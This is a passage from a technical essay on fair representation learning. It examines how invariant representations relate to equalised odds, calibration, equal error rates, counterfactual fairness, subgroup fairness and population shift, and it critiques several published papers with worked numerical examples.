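Expanding the information that Z carries about A and Y together in both orders gives I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y | A) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;A | Y). When I(Z;A) = 0, this becomes

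I(Z;A | Y) = I(Z;Y | A) − I(Z;Y).

An invariant representation Z therefore violates equalised odds by exactly the additional information it provides about the label when the group is known. In the hiring example, Z provides 0.5 bits about ability when the group is known and 0.19 bits when it is not, so the violation is 0.31 bits.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) say in *Fair Representation* that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, predictions from a representation Z without sensitive information are not necessarily fair by every definition. They add the condition that Z predicts the label well. If Z has no sensitive information and predicts the label perfectly, which requires equal base rates, seven gaps between groups all vanish, including those for equalised odds and calibration. If both conditions hold only approximately, the gaps grow at most linearly with the shortfall. Shen and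 colleagues argue that tasks where Z does not predict well matter less, because nobody is likely to deploy inaccurate predictions. This seems too optimistic, since many firms would be happy to use the entry test, which gives the right answer for 75% of applicants.

### Training for equalised odds instead

Training can target I(Z;A | Y) = 0 instead of I(Z;A) = 0. Every predictor on Z then satisfies equalised odds, by the data-processing inequality applied separately for each label. This weaker condition, which Parikh and colleagues tried in the experiments described earlier, allows a perfect predictor.

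Adversarial training needs only one change, a separate discriminator for each label value that learns only from people with that label. The optimal discriminators output p(a | z, y), so their average log-probability is I(Z;A | Y) − H(A | Y). The comparison with a constant encoder then works as before and gives

I(Z;A | Y) ≤ (L_const − L_min) / λ.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train two such discriminators but replace the logarithmic loss with the balanced error rate, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. A rare class then counts as much as a common one. They also prove that, once the vectors meet the criterion exactly, no predictor has a parity gap larger than the difference in base rates. The exact value follows from the definition of equalised odds:

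parity gap = |π₀ − π₁| · |true positive rate − false positive rate|.

With the lending base rates, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups give a demographic parity gap of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues say their method achieves equalised odds "without impacting demographic parity", but they compare it with a perfect predictor, whose gap here is 0.3. Predictions from an invariant representation would have no gap.

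In *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) use information theory to study the conditional criterion. They look for an encoder that maximises I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;A | Y) = 0 and a limit on I(Z;X). They also limit how far the mix of groups at any representation vector may differ from the mix in the population. When that limit is tight, mutual information is nearly quadratic, and they find good encoders from the singular vectors of a matrix.

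However, they assume that X is independent of A among people with the same label. Any encoder that receives only X then satisfies equalised odds, because I(Z;A | Y) cannot exceed I(X;A | Y), which is zero. The only fairness constraint with any effect in their problem is the limit on the mix of groups, an approximate form of demographic parity.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* makes the same assumption for one of its results, which depends on it more heavily. If X is independent of A given the label, and every label occurs in every group, a predictor that satisfies equalised odds exactly gains nothing from seeing A. Under demographic parity, however, an encoder that receives A can often keep more information while hiding A.

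The paper also plots the highest achievable I(Ŷ;Y) against the violation I(Ŷ;A | Y). When predictors can randomise, this curve is concave, so each further equal reduction in the violation loses at least as much information about the label as the one before. For training, the paper replaces the discriminator with an estimate from sample frequencies, which works when the label and the attribute are discrete, even if they take many values. Like the 2012 method of Kamishima and colleagues, this method constrains one model's predictions but does not constrain other uses of the data.

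The conditional criterion is also tied to a task. The designer needs the task's labels during training, and *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that one representation can rarely serve two tasks. If Z predicts both labels perfectly, someone can compute the second label from Z and use it as a decision, so it must satisfy equalised odds with respect to the first label, and vice versa. Suppose 80% of group 0 could repay a small loan and 40% could repay a large one, while in group 1 the shares are 50% and 20%. Anyone who could repay a large loan could also repay a small one. A lender who approves only people who could repay a large loan then approves 50% of the people in group 0 who could repay a small loan, but 40% of those in group 1, which violates equalised odds for the small-loan task.

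Lechner and colleagues conclude that both tasks must have equal base rates across the groups, unless the two labels are the same. Their proof omits a second exception, complementary tasks such as predicting repayment and predicting default, where a single bit serves both tasks regardless of the base rates.

### Calibration

If a score is calibrated within a group, its average there equals the group's base rate. A score computed from an invariant Z has the same distribution, and so the same average, in both groups, so it can be calibrated in both only if their base rates are equal. With the lending base rates, an average score of 0.35 would be 0.15 too low for group 0 and 0.15 too high for group 1.

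Equal base rates again do not guarantee calibration within each group. In the hiring example, 75% of the people who pass the test can do the job, so a score of 0.75 is correct for them overall, but the true share is 100% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Requiring I(Z;A | Y) = 0 instead does not restore calibration either. Zhao and Gordon cite earlier proofs that, when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both equalised odds and calibration.

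### Equal error rates

Accuracy parity requires a predictor to be wrong equally often in each group. Zhao and Gordon present it as a benefit of invariant representations, on certain conditions. Let h₀\* and h₁\* be the most accurate decision rules on Z for the two groups, and let n₀ and n₁ be their error rates, which Zhao and Gordon call noise. Theorem 3.3, applied to predictors on Z, states that

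|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV(p₀, p₁) + min( P₀(h₀\* ≠ h₁\*), P₁(h₀\* ≠ h₁\*) ),

where P₀ and P₁ are probabilities within each group. The proof first replaces the label with the group's best rule, which changes each error rate by at most the noise. It then compares how often the predictor disagrees with each rule.

Invariance makes the total variation distance zero, but the other terms remain. The error rates are guaranteed to be equal if there is no noise and the best decision for a given vector is the same in both groups. In the hiring example, the noise in group 1 and the difference in error rates are both 0.5.

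These conditions are strict because the theorem's upper bound on the error gap is never smaller than the difference in base rates, whatever the representation. In each group, the base rate differs from the share of people the best rule approves by at most the noise, and the bound's remaining terms are at least as large as the difference between the two groups' approval shares. On the Adult census records, the bound is therefore at least 0.197, but the network trained without an adversary already had a smaller error gap of 0.115.

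Adversarial training barely changed the error gap. As the adversary's weight rose to 50, the parity gap fell sharply, but the error gap only fell from 0.115 to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise and to differences between the best prediction rules for men and women.

Two groups can also have equal error rates and still be treated unequally. In the lending example, both groups have an error rate of 0.15, but the errors are wrongful refusals in group 0 and bad loans in group 1.

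### The same person with a different gender

Bose and Hamilton expect that, once a user has pressed the button, "the recommendation would be the same regardless of their gender". Zero mutual information does not guarantee this. Let B be 1 for users who prefer thrillers and 0 for those who prefer comedies, with an even split among both men and women. Let the encoder output Z = B xor A, where A is 0 for men and 1 for women. Z equals B for men and 1 − B for women, so it is 1 for half of each gender and I(Z;A) = 0. A system that recommends thrillers when Z = 1 and comedies when Z = 0 gives thrillers to the men who like them and the women who do not. If any user's gender were different and their taste the same, Z would flip and the system would recommend the other genre.

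A task loss would normally rule out this code, because nobody can infer a user's taste from Z alone. But a useful encoder that receives the attribute has a milder version of the problem, because it can give two people with the same record different vectors.

Whether this is unfair depends on why the groups' records differ. If membership of a group itself changes someone's record, for instance through discrimination at school, comparing people with identical records may be the wrong test. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead compare each person with the same person in another group. Their criterion requires the prediction to have the same distribution in both cases. The calculation uses a causal model and has three steps:

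- Infer the person's background characteristics, which the group does not affect, from their actual record and group.
- Change the group in the model.
- Recompute everything that the group influences, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that race, even though it never sees anyone's race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race removes the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and the resulting prices are counterfactually fair. More generally, they prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence.

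Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. If they were right, zero information would deliver the button's promise after all. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, refutes this with an encoder much like one described earlier. Suppose X has a normal distribution in each group, and the prediction is

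Ŷ = (X − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.

Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation across people between the values of X that each person would have in the two groups. If ρ = 1, everyone keeps their relative position, and changing a person's group would not change Ŷ. If ρ = 0.5, the change in a person's score has a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the scores themselves. We observe each person in only one group, so we cannot determine ρ from any amount of data on X and A. We therefore cannot tell from the vectors and the data whether the predictor is counterfactually fair.

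Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee parity either. Parents' income is correlated with a child's race, but the child's race does not cause it. A predictor that uses only parents' income is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, but it can still have a large parity gap. Kusner and colleagues would reply that the mother's race should also be a protected attribute, and that the predictor would then fail their test.

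Dwork and colleagues propose a criterion that needs no causal model. It requires people who are similar for the task at hand, according to a chosen measure, to have similar chances of each outcome. Suppose that in the lending example people count as identical if they share the same repayment status, and as completely different otherwise. Everyone who would repay must then have the same chance of approval, and everyone who would not must share a chance that may be different. The parity gap is 0.3 times the difference between these two chances, so demographic parity requires them to be equal. Both criteria therefore hold only if the lender ignores repayment status, for the same algebraic reason as with equalised odds.

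### Combinations of attributes

Let A₁ be gender and A₂ be one of two age bands, independent and each evenly split. Then Z = A₁ xor A₂ is independent of gender and independent of age, but it separates people by the combination of the two. Say Z is 1 for young women and older men, and 0 for older women and young men. A lender who approves everyone with Z = 1 and refuses everyone else approves half of the women, half of the men and half of each age band, but refuses every older woman and every young man.

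Bose and Hamilton acknowledge in a footnote that their constraints do not imply fairness for such subgroups. Their system has one discriminator per attribute, and none of them has any reason to detect this code. The remedy is to treat the combination as a single attribute, since

I(Z; A₁, A₂) = I(Z;A₁) + I(Z;A₂ | A₁),

and separate discriminators for the two attributes do not penalise the last term.

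The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. The ten binary attributes in Bose and Hamilton's Reddit experiment have 1,024 combinations. With about 367,000 users, each combination would have 358 users on average, and many would have far fewer. An auditor could not estimate rates precisely for these small groups, and a given amount of mutual information allows larger gaps for them.

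Subgroups can also come from attributes that are not sensitive. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but in one group it picks people who are likely to want the product, and in the other it picks people who are unlikely to. Exposure to the advert then carries no information about group membership, but a click carries a great deal.

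### Other data and other populations

Clicks are an example of data that arrive after the encoder has done its work. If a predictor sees both Z and some other data W, the relevant quantity is

I(Z, W; A) = I(W;A) + I(Z;A | W).

The condition I(Z;A) = 0 does not control the last term, as the earlier example of a coin flip stored in another file showed. Lechner and colleagues use a similar pair of features, each independent of the group on its own, to argue that nobody can judge the fairness of a single feature without knowing which others a model will use. A data owner could train against I(Z;A | W) only if they knew W in advance.

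Invariance on one population also does not guarantee invariance on another. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any decision rule that does not give everyone the same decision, there is a population on which the rule almost completely violates demographic parity. Such a population can consist of members of one group who are approved under the rule and members of the other who are refused. No informative deterministic encoder can therefore guarantee parity on every population, and they call the search for such a guarantee "basically a futile effort".

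Their illustration is less convincing. They contrast a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. But changing the group sizes does no harm if the people within each group are typical of that group, because Z still has the same distribution in both, apart from chance.

Harm comes from changes in who applies within a group, and these changes can seem harmless. One of the earlier encoders output only whether X took the middle of three values. In each group, 30% of applicants had that value, while 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 had the first value. Suppose an advertising campaign doubles applications from people with the first value, regardless of their group. The middle value now accounts for 20% of applicants in group 0 and 25% in group 1, so a lender who approves only applicants with that value has a parity gap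 of 0.05.

If the distribution of X changes by a total variation distance of δ₀ in one group and δ₁ in the other, and the encoder receives only X, the new gap is at most δ₀ + δ₁. Lechner and colleagues' proof uses populations far from the original one, so a bank whose applicants change slowly faces a much smaller risk.

### When demographic parity is the right aim

Equalised odds, calibration and equal error rates treat the recorded labels as true. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy, and when regulations or standards require it. In the earlier example of biased loan records, 60% of group 1's reliable borrowers appeared as defaulters. A lender who follows those records satisfies equalised odds as measured against them, but refuses most of the group's reliable borrowers. Demographic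 parity compares approval rates without using the labels, so label errors cannot hide a difference in those rates.

A second defence comes from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which derives fairness criteria from how much each combination of decision and label benefits the person. If the benefit depends only on the decision, equal average benefit across groups requires equal rates of positive decisions. Seeing a job advert plausibly meets this condition, but a loan does not, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than an applicant the bank turned away. If some characteristic justifies different treatment, the rates need to be equal only among people who share it.

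Defenders of demographic parity also answer the charge that it allows careless selection. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that parity should come with a requirement to make the best possible predictions under it, which rules out random selection from one group if the data allow something better. This requirement addresses carelessness and much deliberate sabotage, but it does not help in the hiring example, where the firm cannot select better from group 1 until it has a better test. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) adds the constraint that similar people be treated similarly, because adjusting predictions to achieve parity can violate it.

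Dwork and colleagues consider demographic parity inadequate on its own, but they offer a way to impose it, which they call fair affirmative action. They match each member of one group at random to members of the other, favouring similar people and ensuring that the matches cover the other group evenly. The vendor then makes decisions for the second group only, and each member of the first group receives the decision of their match. Both groups get positive decisions at the same rate, similar people within each group have similar chances, and the vendor cannot pick out the weakest members of the first group. The method requires everyone's group membership and a measure of similarity that people accept as fair, and Dwork and colleagues regard finding such a measure as one of the hardest parts of their approach.
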